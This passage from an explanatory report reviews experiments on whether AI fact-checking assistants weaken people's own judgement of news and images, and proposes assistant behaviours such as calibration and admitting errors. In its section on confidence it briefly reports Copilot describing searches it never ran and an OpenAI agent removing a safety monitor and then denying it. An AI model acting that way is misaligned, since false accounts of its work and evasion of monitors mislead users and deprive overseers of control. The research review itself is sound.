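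Some errors could discourage people more directly, by making them think that they are the ones who are confused. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. A user who believed Gemini would wrongly doubt her own memory, which Abramson and colleagues would call a personal explanation for the assistant's failure. If she concluded that she couldn't trust her judgement in general, their theory predicts that she would try less hard next time. However, the audit assessed only the answers, not how users reacted to them.

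DW's report on the EBU and BBC study quotes Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, warning that people who are unsure what to believe "end up trusting nothing at all", which can put them off taking part in democracy. He may be right, but the study did not test this. None of the audits, surveys or experiments described here tracks whether an assistant's mistakes lead people to lose interest in the truth generally, which makes this the least tested step in the argument that unreliable AI causes epistemic apathy.

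Researchers could use public posts on X for a first test of whether wrong answers from AI discourage people from checking facts. They could find people who received a wrong answer from Grok that someone else corrected in the same thread, and compare how often they later asked for fact-checks with how often similar users did after a correct answer. A fall would be hard to interpret, because those who stopped asking might have moved to a better source. An AI company could run a stronger test by notifying a randomly chosen half of the people who received answers it now knows were wrong. It could then measure whether the notified users were more likely than the rest to open more sources, ask fewer questions or stop using the assistant. With permission to track users' other browsing and searches, researchers could also see whether the people who left looked for answers elsewhere.

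## Experiments on what AI help does to people's own judgement

Even an AI assistant that never made a mistake could leave people worse at judging the news themselves, or less willing to try. To test this, researchers have to take the AI away and give people items they haven't discussed with it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, with 80 participants and a small set of news pictures with headlines. Some were genuine but looked implausible, such as a photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's, and others were fakes that looked credible.

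Participants judged four items, then discussed each one for three rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the correct answer. Accuracy on these items rose from about 60% to 90%. When participants then judged four new items alone, their accuracy was about 60% again. They had apparently learned the answers without learning how to find them, though three rounds of conversation per item is little instruction.

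### Changing a belief

Rani and colleagues adapted their instructions to the model from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In that study, people who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, and an AI argued against their reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

To find out which part of the conversation changes people's beliefs, the same researchers varied one feature of the dialogue at a time in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the dialogue, and typically started at around 80.

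| What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Ordinary dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's answers half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
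| Ordinary dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the dialogue's effect. The first experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points, but people evidently weren't just deferring to a machine or enjoying a friendly chat. People who distrusted AI changed their minds somewhat less than others, but still substantially.

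This is encouraging evidence about people often assumed to be impossible to persuade with facts. If they had stopped caring what was true, good counterarguments should have made little difference. But most kept their belief. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after the ordinary dialogue. Considering evidence someone provides also takes much less effort than looking for it. And because the AI argued against whichever theory a participant named, the experiments can't show whether anyone became better at telling real conspiracies from imaginary ones.

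An AI that changes people's beliefs can also make them less accurate. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some participants whether they believed each one. They measured discernment as the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while those by ChatGPT 3.5 lowered it by 4.5 points, a drop that could have been due to chance.

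ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but only three of the 20 true ones as true. It labelled four true headlines as false, and belief in those fell by about 13 points. It gave an uncertain verdict on two false headlines, and belief in those rose by 9 points. These six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Newer assistants with web search make fewer such mistakes, so the overall result is probably out of date, but people might still follow a wrong verdict.

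Other participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer. When they looked, they were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They may have looked more often when they were already inclined to believe the headline, so this result doesn't show that the correct answers backfired.

### A month of conversations

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month to see whether more practice with an AI would teach them anything. In sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four news pictures with headlines, two real and two AI-generated, and said how confident they were. They discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

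When a participant had judged an item wrongly, the AI argued for the correct answer, and people changed their minds in 81% of these conversations. When they had been right, the AI agreed, and they almost always kept their answer. The AI was unusually reliable because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong.

The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But when they judged new items alone at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

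Participants' accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real items barely changed. They were accepting more fakes as real, so their discernment (d′) fell and their response bias moved towards "real". This is almost the opposite of generalized doubt. It doesn't look like random clicking either, which should have pushed accuracy on real items towards 50% as well. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had come to trust the AI to do the checking became less vigilant themselves.

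However, everyone in the study had AI help, so the study can't establish that the AI caused the decline. Participants may have grown bored with the task by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a comparison group to separate such explanations.

The judgements people made at the start of each session offer a partial check. Accuracy on these fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues conclude that the steeper fall at the end of sessions came at least partly from short-term dependence on the AI, or from tiredness. But the two falls differ by only 8.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so they could easily reflect the same decline.

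The researchers recorded participants' confidence but don't report how it changed across the group. They quote individuals, including one who was 50% confident that a photograph of aircraft wreckage was real before the conversation and 100% confident afterwards. In written comments, 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the AI to saying it had helped them learn. Since the group as a whole had not improved, some of these 18 were probably mistaken, which would be overconfidence rather than low self-efficacy. However, the researchers' sorting of these comments is not very reliable. They use one participant's admission of being "fairly passive" as an example both of people growing sceptical of the AI and of becoming dependent on it.

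### What happened to people who had no AI

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with a comparison group. Their 961 American participants judged whether the evidence supported, refuted or could not settle claims about politics, health and international affairs. One group read an AI system's verdict with its sources. A second explored the evidence with the same system, choosing what to look into and giving provisional judgements along the way. A third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, who searched for evidence themselves. Ten days after the first session, everyone who returned judged claims without help.

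| Share of claims judged correctly | Straight after the session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the AI's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Explored evidence with the AI | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |

People who had used the AI did about as well on new claims as people who had read unrelated news. One session with the AI brought no measurable improvement, and the margins of error rule out a loss of more than about 10 points. That makes it less likely that AI help alone explains the 15-point fall in the month-long study. Both studies could still be right if the harm builds up over several sessions, or if it appears right after people use the AI and then wears off.

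The corrections also faded quickly, unlike the changes in conspiracy beliefs, possibly because the conspiracy believers were defending their own ideas, whereas Churina and colleagues chose the claims for their participants. People may forget the verdict on a claim they never cared about.

The people who searched for themselves did much better on new claims, but this result needs more caution because the researchers did not randomly assign people between this group and the others, and only 46% of the group returned, compared with 67% of the news readers. Those who came back may have been the most capable or interested. Still, dropout alone probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. If 67% had returned, the extra people would have had to get as few as 28% of the new claims right to bring the group down to the news readers' level, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three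 answers.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, the two AI groups averaged about 4.4 straight after the session, compared with 3.8 for the news readers. Ten days later all three groups were between 3.7 and 3.9, so the AI had caused no lasting overconfidence or loss of confidence. The people who had searched for themselves averaged 4.3, although they were judging different claims. The revised theory of helplessness would predict their higher confidence if successful checking gives people a sense of control.

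Searching also seems to have been unpleasant. Participants in the self-search group rated their second session 3.5 out of 5, while no other session scored below 4.4. Before the experiment, the researchers gave eight people 10 to 15 minutes to check a claim with ordinary web tools, and many gave up within five minutes out of frustration or fatigue. People may therefore be most likely to give up on searching for themselves, even though it is the method most likely to build skill.

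### Giving up after the AI is gone

Accuracy can fall even when people are trying hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring effort by letting participants skip questions. The questions were about fractions or short reading passages, not news. In each of three experiments, some participants had GPT-5 as an assistant for the early questions, then lost it without warning for the last three. Other participants worked without AI throughout.

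| Last three questions | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The evidence that AI help can worsen people's later performance is much stronger from these three experiments than from the month-long news study, because the experiments had comparison groups. In all three, people who had used AI solved significantly fewer questions on their own. They also skipped more questions, but in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

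The first experiment probably exaggerates both effects. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early questions, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had copied the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they avoided this bias by testing everyone beforehand without help, and the effects were smaller. In the reading experiment, they also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

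Skipping a question is a reasonable measure of giving up, but it isn't quite epistemic apathy. Participants had no stake in the answers, since their pay did not depend on them, and some may just have been annoyed at losing a tool they had been using a minute earlier. Liu and colleagues think that getting instant answers changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. In the earlier calculation about whether checking is worth the effort, this would mean that checking takes no longer than before but feels like more effort. If the same happens with news, someone used to asking Grok whether a post is true might find even a thirty-second image search too much trouble. Nobody has tested this, and Liu and colleagues measured the effect only immediately after a session of about 15 minutes.

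### Verdicts, hints and questions

How people use an AI may matter more than whether they use it. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the participants who had the assistant what they mainly used it for.

| Main use of the AI | Share of participants | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
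| Didn't use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who had never had AI. The groups had not differed significantly on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the hint-seekers were already better at fractions. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and someone who asks for a hint when the full answer is available probably wants to learn, so giving everyone hints might not make the others persist.

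*Don't just tell me, ask me* (Danry et al., 2023) compared AI explanations phrased as questions with explanations that stated the reason outright. People who received the questions were better at telling logically sound statements from unsound ones. Some people whose AI told them the answer said they went along with it because it sounded knowledgeable. The study tested people only while they had the AI's help, so it doesn't show how well they would reason after losing it.

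In the month-long news study, the AI sometimes asked guiding questions, such as which details of a story the person could verify. When it did, participants tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new fakes afterwards (0.29). This pattern is familiar from teaching, where practice that feels difficult often teaches more.

But the researchers did not assign the guiding questions, and the AI adapted its replies to each person. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people judged fakes before the AI helped them in each session. Part of that may reflect learning from earlier sessions, as Rani and colleagues suggest, but the AI may also have asked more questions of people who already reasoned well. The researchers also compared about twenty features of the conversations with several measures of accuracy, so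 some correlations would look significant by chance.

The experiment by Churina and colleagues is a stronger test because it randomly assigned people to receive either a verdict or guided exploration. Ten days later, the two groups did about equally well on new claims. But the guided version also gave its own conclusion after people had reviewed the evidence, so the experiment didn't purely compare answering with questioning. An AI that never gave a conclusion might have different effects.

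Churina and colleagues claim one lasting advantage for guided exploration, which is that participants kept the habit of engaging with evidence even though their accuracy had fallen. If so, this would be some of the best evidence that an AI can protect people against apathy. But the researchers measured persistence as the size of the change in people's use of checking strategies between the two sessions, ignoring its direction. That change was about 1.35 to 1.55 standard deviations, almost the same as the original increase of 1.39 to 1.53, so the figures are at least as consistent with the habit having disappeared.

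### Teaching people to spot fakes

Direct teaching has had somewhat better results than conversation. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The first gave written tips about common errors in AI-generated images, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows. The second illustrated each tip with a fake image. The third turned the illustrated tips into a game with points and a timer. The fourth gave no tips, but had people judge ten images and told them whether they had judged each one correctly. The fifth explained how image generators work.

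Afterwards, participants judged 15 new images, ten of them fake. The d′ and c values in the last two columns of the table are approximate because they were calculated from group averages, using the earlier formulas. A negative c means that participants leaned towards answering "real".

| | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | Discernment, d′ | Response bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | −0.35 |
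| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | −0.23 |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | −0.09 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | −0.24 |
| Feedback only | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 | −0.38 |
| How AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 | −0.31 |

The illustrated tips raised the share of fakes that people recognised by 13 percentage points, and the written tips raised it by 7.5. The other three lessons made no significant difference. The illustrated tips made people better at telling real images from fake ones, but also more likely to call any image fake, which accounts for a substantial part of the 13 points.

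Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive. For the illustrated tips, the margin of error runs from a gain of about one point in recognising real images to a loss of about nine. If the observed loss of four points is right, the tips improve overall accuracy only where more than about 23% of images are fake, and would make people slightly less accurate on a feed where 10% are fake.

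A preregistered repeat with 600 people was more favourable to the illustrated tips. They raised recognition of fakes from 68.5% to 81.1% and left recognition of real images almost unchanged (83.1%, against 83.3% without a lesson). The game raised recognition of fakes to 77.7% but lowered recognition of real images to 74.8%. Its players were about as good at telling fake images from real ones as people who had no lesson (d′ of about 1.43, compared with 1.45), so the game had apparently taught them only to say "fake" more often.

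Two weeks after the main experiment, none of the lessons had a significant effect. In the repeat, only the illustrated tips had one after two weeks. People who had seen them recognised 77.5% of fakes, while people who had received no lesson recognised 68.9%. So the effect of a lesson of a few minutes can sometimes last two weeks, although visual clues like the ones in these tips go out of date.

The group that received only feedback is also relevant to learned helplessness. These people were told about every mistake they made on ten images but not how to avoid more. Afterwards they were, if anything, more confident in their ability than people who had no lesson (74 out of 100, against 68, a difference that could be chance). A few corrections evidently don't make people feel helpless. But the practice fakes contained fairly obvious errors, so participants may not have failed very often. Feedback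 on fakes that nobody could spot would be a harder test and closer to the experience the theory describes.

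## Assistant behaviours that could restore confidence in one's own judgement

In most experiments on AI help, people judged claims well while an assistant helped them, but no better than before once the help ended. The table lists seven assistant behaviours that might have a more lasting benefit. The goal is justified confidence, meaning that people are as sure of their own judgement as its accuracy warrants, and keep using it.

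| Behaviour | Grade |
|---|---|
| Confirming true content as readily as rejecting false content | Supported indirectly |
| Separating "fake" from "not yet verified" | Untested |
| Stating how sure it is and what it checked | Untested |
| Asking for the user's judgement first, then giving feedback | Tested directly, no lasting benefit found |
| Showing steps the user can repeat | Supported indirectly |
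| Reducing help as the user's skill grows | Untested |
| Admitting and correcting errors | Untested |

"Tested directly" means researchers varied the behaviour, or a package containing it, and measured how well people judged new material on their own. A behaviour is "indirectly supported" if related experiments suggest that it helps. The grades don't measure whether a behaviour makes an assistant's answers more accurate.

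### True, fake and not yet verified

If an assistant tells someone only when a post is false, she learns to be suspicious but never learns which of her suspicions were wrong. An assistant that also confirms genuine videos corrects her when she doubted one and shows her that her judgement worked when she believed it. According to the revised theory of helplessness, such successes matter more than failures.

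The support for this comes from experiments that tested other questions. The ChatGPT fact-checks that DeVerna and colleagues tested rarely confirmed true headlines and did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, a more accurate system improved people's judgements of the same claims, though not of new ones. Nobody has compared two assistants that differ only in how readily they confirm things.

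Confirming a fake can do more harm than dismissing a real video. Take the harms from the earlier example, 3 units for believing a fake and 1 for dismissing something real. An assistant that puts the probability that a video is genuine at p should then call it genuine rather than fake only if

3 × (1 − p) < 1 × p

which requires p to be above 75%. So an assistant can treat true and false content fairly without confirming as many posts as it rejects. It should look as hard for evidence that a video is genuine as for evidence that it is fake, and report either when it finds it.

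If an assistant is only 60% sure about a video, it should say that it has not yet verified the video rather than call it fake. This describes the state of its search without making a claim about the video itself. GPT-5 failed to make this distinction when it called a Reuters photograph AI-generated after a failed search. A user who is told that a video is fake has no reason to look further, but may come back the next day if told that it is not yet verified.

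How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 70% chance that the mayor's video is real. If it is real, the local paper has a 5% chance of confirming it within an hour and a 60% chance of confirming it within a week. Assume the paper would never confirm a fake. Finding no report after an hour should lower her estimate only to 69%, but finding none after a week should lower it to 48%. An assistant helps her make this judgement by telling her how long ago a video appeared and who would normally have reported on it by now.

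An assistant can also use "not yet verified" to avoid ever being wrong. The phrase sounds a little like politicians' claim that nobody can know what's true these days, and people may misread it. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, uncertain verdicts on false headlines made people believe the headlines more. The phrase is probably safer if the assistant adds what would settle the question, such as the original file or a second recording, but researchers haven't tested that either.

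### How sure it is and what it checked

An assistant is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure, and likewise at other levels of confidence. This would let users save their effort for the answers that need it. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time overall, but half of its answers are 95% reliable and the other half 65%. Suppose also that a user has her own way of checking answers, which is right 90% of the time.

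| What she does | Accuracy | Answers she has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 80% | None |
| Relies on her own check every time | 90% | All |
| Accepts the 95% answers and checks the rest | 92.5% | Half |

The last policy is the most accurate and takes half the effort of checking everything, but she can follow it only if the assistant tells her which answers to check. She often can't rely on today's assistants to do this, because their wording is a poor guide to their accuracy. Giving her an unjustified figure such as "95% sure" would be worse than giving no figure.

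A list of checks has a similar weakness. Copilot described image searches that it had never run. More recently, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and had then denied it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A developer could have separate software log each search and show the user the log, rather than relying on the model's own account.

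### Provenance data and watermarks

Two of the checks an assistant can run are for information that a camera or an AI generator put in the file. One is for provenance data, a record of how the file was made and edited. The main standard for this data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard computes a short fingerprint of the picture, stores it in the record, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can later recompute the fingerprint and check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record since the signing.

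A valid record shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not whether the scene was staged or what the builder's cash was for. It is also easy to lose, because screenshots do not carry it over and many platforms strip it from uploaded files.

A watermark is part of the content itself. SynthID, Google's version, slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but Google's software can detect. It can survive a screenshot, but it conveys much less information than a signed record. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) reviews the technical weaknesses of watermarks. Some attacks that regenerate an image erase up to 99% of the signal, and researchers have forged marks on human work. Companies use incompatible schemes, and some models add no mark at all. SynthID's text watermark becomes much harder to detect after extensive rewriting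 or translation.

The numbers below show what an assistant should conclude from each check if 30% of videos are fake, 40% of fakes and 1% of genuine videos carry a detectable watermark, and 5% of genuine videos and 0.1% of fakes carry a valid record from a camera.

| Result of the check | Chance that the video is fake |
|---|---|
| No check | 30% |
| Watermark found | 94% |
| No watermark found | 21% |
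| Valid camera record found | 1% |
| No camera record found | 31% |

The woman learns a great deal if she finds a mark or a record, but little if she doesn't. A missing camera record hardly raises the chance that a video is fake, because most genuine videos don't have one either. If 90% of genuine videos carried a record, however, a video without one would have an 81% chance of being fake. Distrusting all videos without a record would then be unfair to people whose older phones can't add one.

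Assistants also need to distinguish "AI-made" from "false". A hospital can use AI to animate accurate medical data, and an unedited photograph can have a false caption. If a newspaper used an AI tool to brighten dark footage of the mayor at a meeting, the result might carry an AI watermark even though the meeting took place. The tool might also invent details, so the paper should publish the original too. An assistant should therefore say how the file was probably made and, separately, whether the claims about it are true.

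Germani and Spitale think that visible "AI-generated" labels encourage people to confuse whether AI made something with whether it is true, and to be less careful about anything without a label. They would prefer a short statement of what the AI did and who checked the result. This would suit a newspaper or a scientist, but a forger would lie, and they accept that such statements can't cover billions of items.

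Experts seem to trust provenance standards more than detection tools, which estimate from a file's appearance whether it is synthetic. In *The Verification Crisis*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 21 researchers, policymakers and other specialists, who rated detection tools at about 3.4 out of 7, the lowest of five remedies. The sample was tiny and came partly from personal recommendations, so the result is only a rough indication of expert opinion.

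### Asking first, showing the steps and helping less

An assistant that asks for the user's judgement before giving its own makes her commit to an answer, so she can't later tell herself she knew all along. Over many videos, she would find out how often she is right. This is the best tested of the seven behaviours, but the results are disappointing. People who used Churina and colleagues' guided version, which asked for provisional judgements, were no better at judging new claims than people given a bare verdict. Feedback alone did not improve discernment in Geissler and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments were short, and the guided version also differed from the bare verdict in other ways.

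Feedback also helps only if it is correct. Suppose the woman judges 70% of videos correctly, the assistant judges 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 38% of the videos, and in 37% of those disagreements the assistant will be wrong, so its feedback would teach her to distrust a sound judgement. An assistant should give this kind of feedback only when someone has already established whether the video is real, which rules out most breaking news.

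Showing the steps of a check has better support. A reverse image search gives the woman and the assistant much the same result, so she can verify the assistant's work and do without the assistant next time. The support is indirect and comes from Geissler and colleagues' illustrated tips, which had a lasting effect in one of two experiments, and from the self-selected group in Churina and colleagues' study who searched for themselves.

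An assistant needs to suggest steps that people will actually take, since many soon give up on ordinary web tools. It could begin with the quickest useful check and suggest another only if the first is inconclusive. It should also favour steps that won't soon go out of date, such as comparing a building with independent photographs of it.

Teachers often withdraw their help gradually as a pupil improves, and an assistant could do the same. It might run the whole search the first time, offer a hint the second time and later only check what the user has found. The nearest evidence is that people who chose to use GPT-5 for hints did better afterwards than people who used it for answers. But Liu and colleagues took the assistant away all at once, so they didn't test gradual withdrawal.

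An assistant would have to keep a record of how well each user judges things to reduce its help sensibly, and some people would not want such a record kept. Withholding an answer could also be dangerous. A resident of Tehran who asks whether an evacuation warning is genuine needs the best available answer at once.

### Admitting errors

When an assistant corrects itself, the user learns that the mistake was not hers, whereas Gemini's answer about the stranded astronauts suggested that the user was at fault. According to Abramson and colleagues' theory, this should help her keep trying, but no experiment has tested whether an assistant's corrections have this effect.

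Admitting errors might also drive people away from a useful tool, as visible mistakes did in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments. And an assistant that apologises whenever a user objects will abandon correct answers, which gives the user another kind of false feedback. It should withdraw a claim because of new evidence and say what that evidence is.

Corrections are hard to deliver because the conversation has usually ended by the time anyone discovers the error. Unless the developer sends one, the user will see it only if she happens to ask again.

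### An illustration: three answers about the mayor's video

The following invented exchange with an assistant illustrates the behaviours. Three hours after the mayor's video appears, the woman uploads it and asks whether it is real.

If an assistant tells a user only that "this video is likely AI-generated," she has an answer but no way to judge it. If a local newspaper later confirms that the video is real, she will have learned only that the assistant can be wrong.

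An assistant might give a blanket warning such as "AI can now create convincing video of anyone, so you can't trust what you see online." This doesn't help her judge the mayor's video, and it applies equally to every other video she will ever see. Such a warning gives people a reason to "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether", as one policy adviser in the survey by Loth and colleagues feared they would.

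With the better behaviours, the assistant first says that it has not verified the video yet and asks what she makes of it. She replies that it looks real to her, because the hands move naturally and she recognises the car park behind the town hall. It then answers:

> "The car park is the better clue. AI can make natural-looking hands, but a forger would need to know what that car park looks like. I compared it with street photographs from last year, and the wall and lamp posts match. I found no Google watermark, but many fakes don't have one. I also found no camera record, but most genuine videos lack one. I searched for earlier copies and found none. I think there is about an 85% chance the footage is genuine, but it doesn't show what the cash was for. You could walk past and see whether the blue skip in the video is really there. The local paper will probably have looked into this by tomorrow,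 so it's worth asking me again then."

She sees the skip on her way home. The next day, she asks again, and the assistant begins with a correction:

> "I was wrong yesterday when I told you there were no earlier copies. A shop owner had posted a recording from another angle two hours before you asked, and I missed it because I searched only for copies of your clip. The two recordings match, so I'm now about 97% sure that the footage is genuine. You were right about the car park. I still don't know why the builder gave him the money."

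A month later, she asks about a video of a flooded street. This time the assistant suggests that she first compare the location herself. It offers to check her conclusion, or to give its own answer if she is in a hurry.

The better answers take longer to read. They are better only if the assistant really made the comparisons it describes and its percentages are well calibrated, and an assistant could produce the same text without checking anything.

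### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their assistants to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models must go beyond interpreting their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values in the new version is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about. By default, the model should also approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants it to.

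The Spec is more specific about decisions than about beliefs. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it says that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may help a user reconsider an angry email, but she decides whether to send it. Applied to the mayor's video, this principle could equally support helping the user weigh the evidence or giving her the quick answer she asked for. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

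An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should empower users to make their own best decisions (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). These changes are relevant to known faults in GPT-5, which answered questions with a false premise poorly, and in ChatGPT, which usually failed to disclose that it could not identify AI-generated video.

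Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and warns that AI can make people complacent and dependent. It also says that relying on an AI can be healthy, in the way that people rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia for things they can't easily check, provided that the AI is reliable and that people's trust would fall if it stopped being so. This is close to the definition of overtrust used here, since it concerns whether reliance matches accuracy.

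*Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to specific rules because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. But a principle such as protecting independent thinking is hard to audit. An outside tester can more easily count how often an assistant names its sources than how often it respects someone's reasoning.

OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It used the developers' own models as judges, and it predates the current versions of both documents, so it can't show how well today's assistants follow them.

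### Overconfidence, impatience and deference

Making people more confident is harmful if they are already too confident. Suppose one user is right about 60% of videos but feels 90% sure of her answers, while another is right about 75% but feels only 50% sure. Encouraging both would make the first user worse calibrated and the second better. An assistant meant to restore justified confidence would sometimes have to make users less confident, so how capable they feel would be a poor measure of its success. In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, some participants credited the AI with helping them learn although the group had not improved.

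Many people also want an answer rather than a lesson, as did most of those who had an assistant in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Insisting on a lesson would be paternalistic and hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule against deciding what users really want. A reasonable compromise is to give the answer first and make the lesson optional. But those who choose the lesson may need it least, as may have been true of the people who asked for hints, so the compromise may do little for those most at risk of giving up.

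A more fundamental objection is that people may not need to judge such things for themselves. If the woman is right about 70% of videos, the assistant is right about 95%, and their mistakes are independent, then the assistant will be right in 89% of their disagreements. She would be right most often if she always accepted its answer. This would not be apathy, just as Scott Alexander's reliance on specialists is not.

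This objection is correct but incomplete, and it will matter more as assistants improve. Deference is justified only if she has good reason to think that the assistant is right 95% of the time, and the assistant's own assurances are not a good reason. Published audits would help, and she could also check a few answers herself. If she checks 20, the chance of finding at most one mistake is 74% if the assistant is 95% accurate, but only 7% if it is 80% accurate. At thirty seconds per reverse image search, this would take her ten minutes, though many answers would take longer to check. She would need a separate sample for each kind of question, because an assistant that is excellent on the day's news may be very poor at assessing videos, and she would need to repeat the checks when the developer changed the model.
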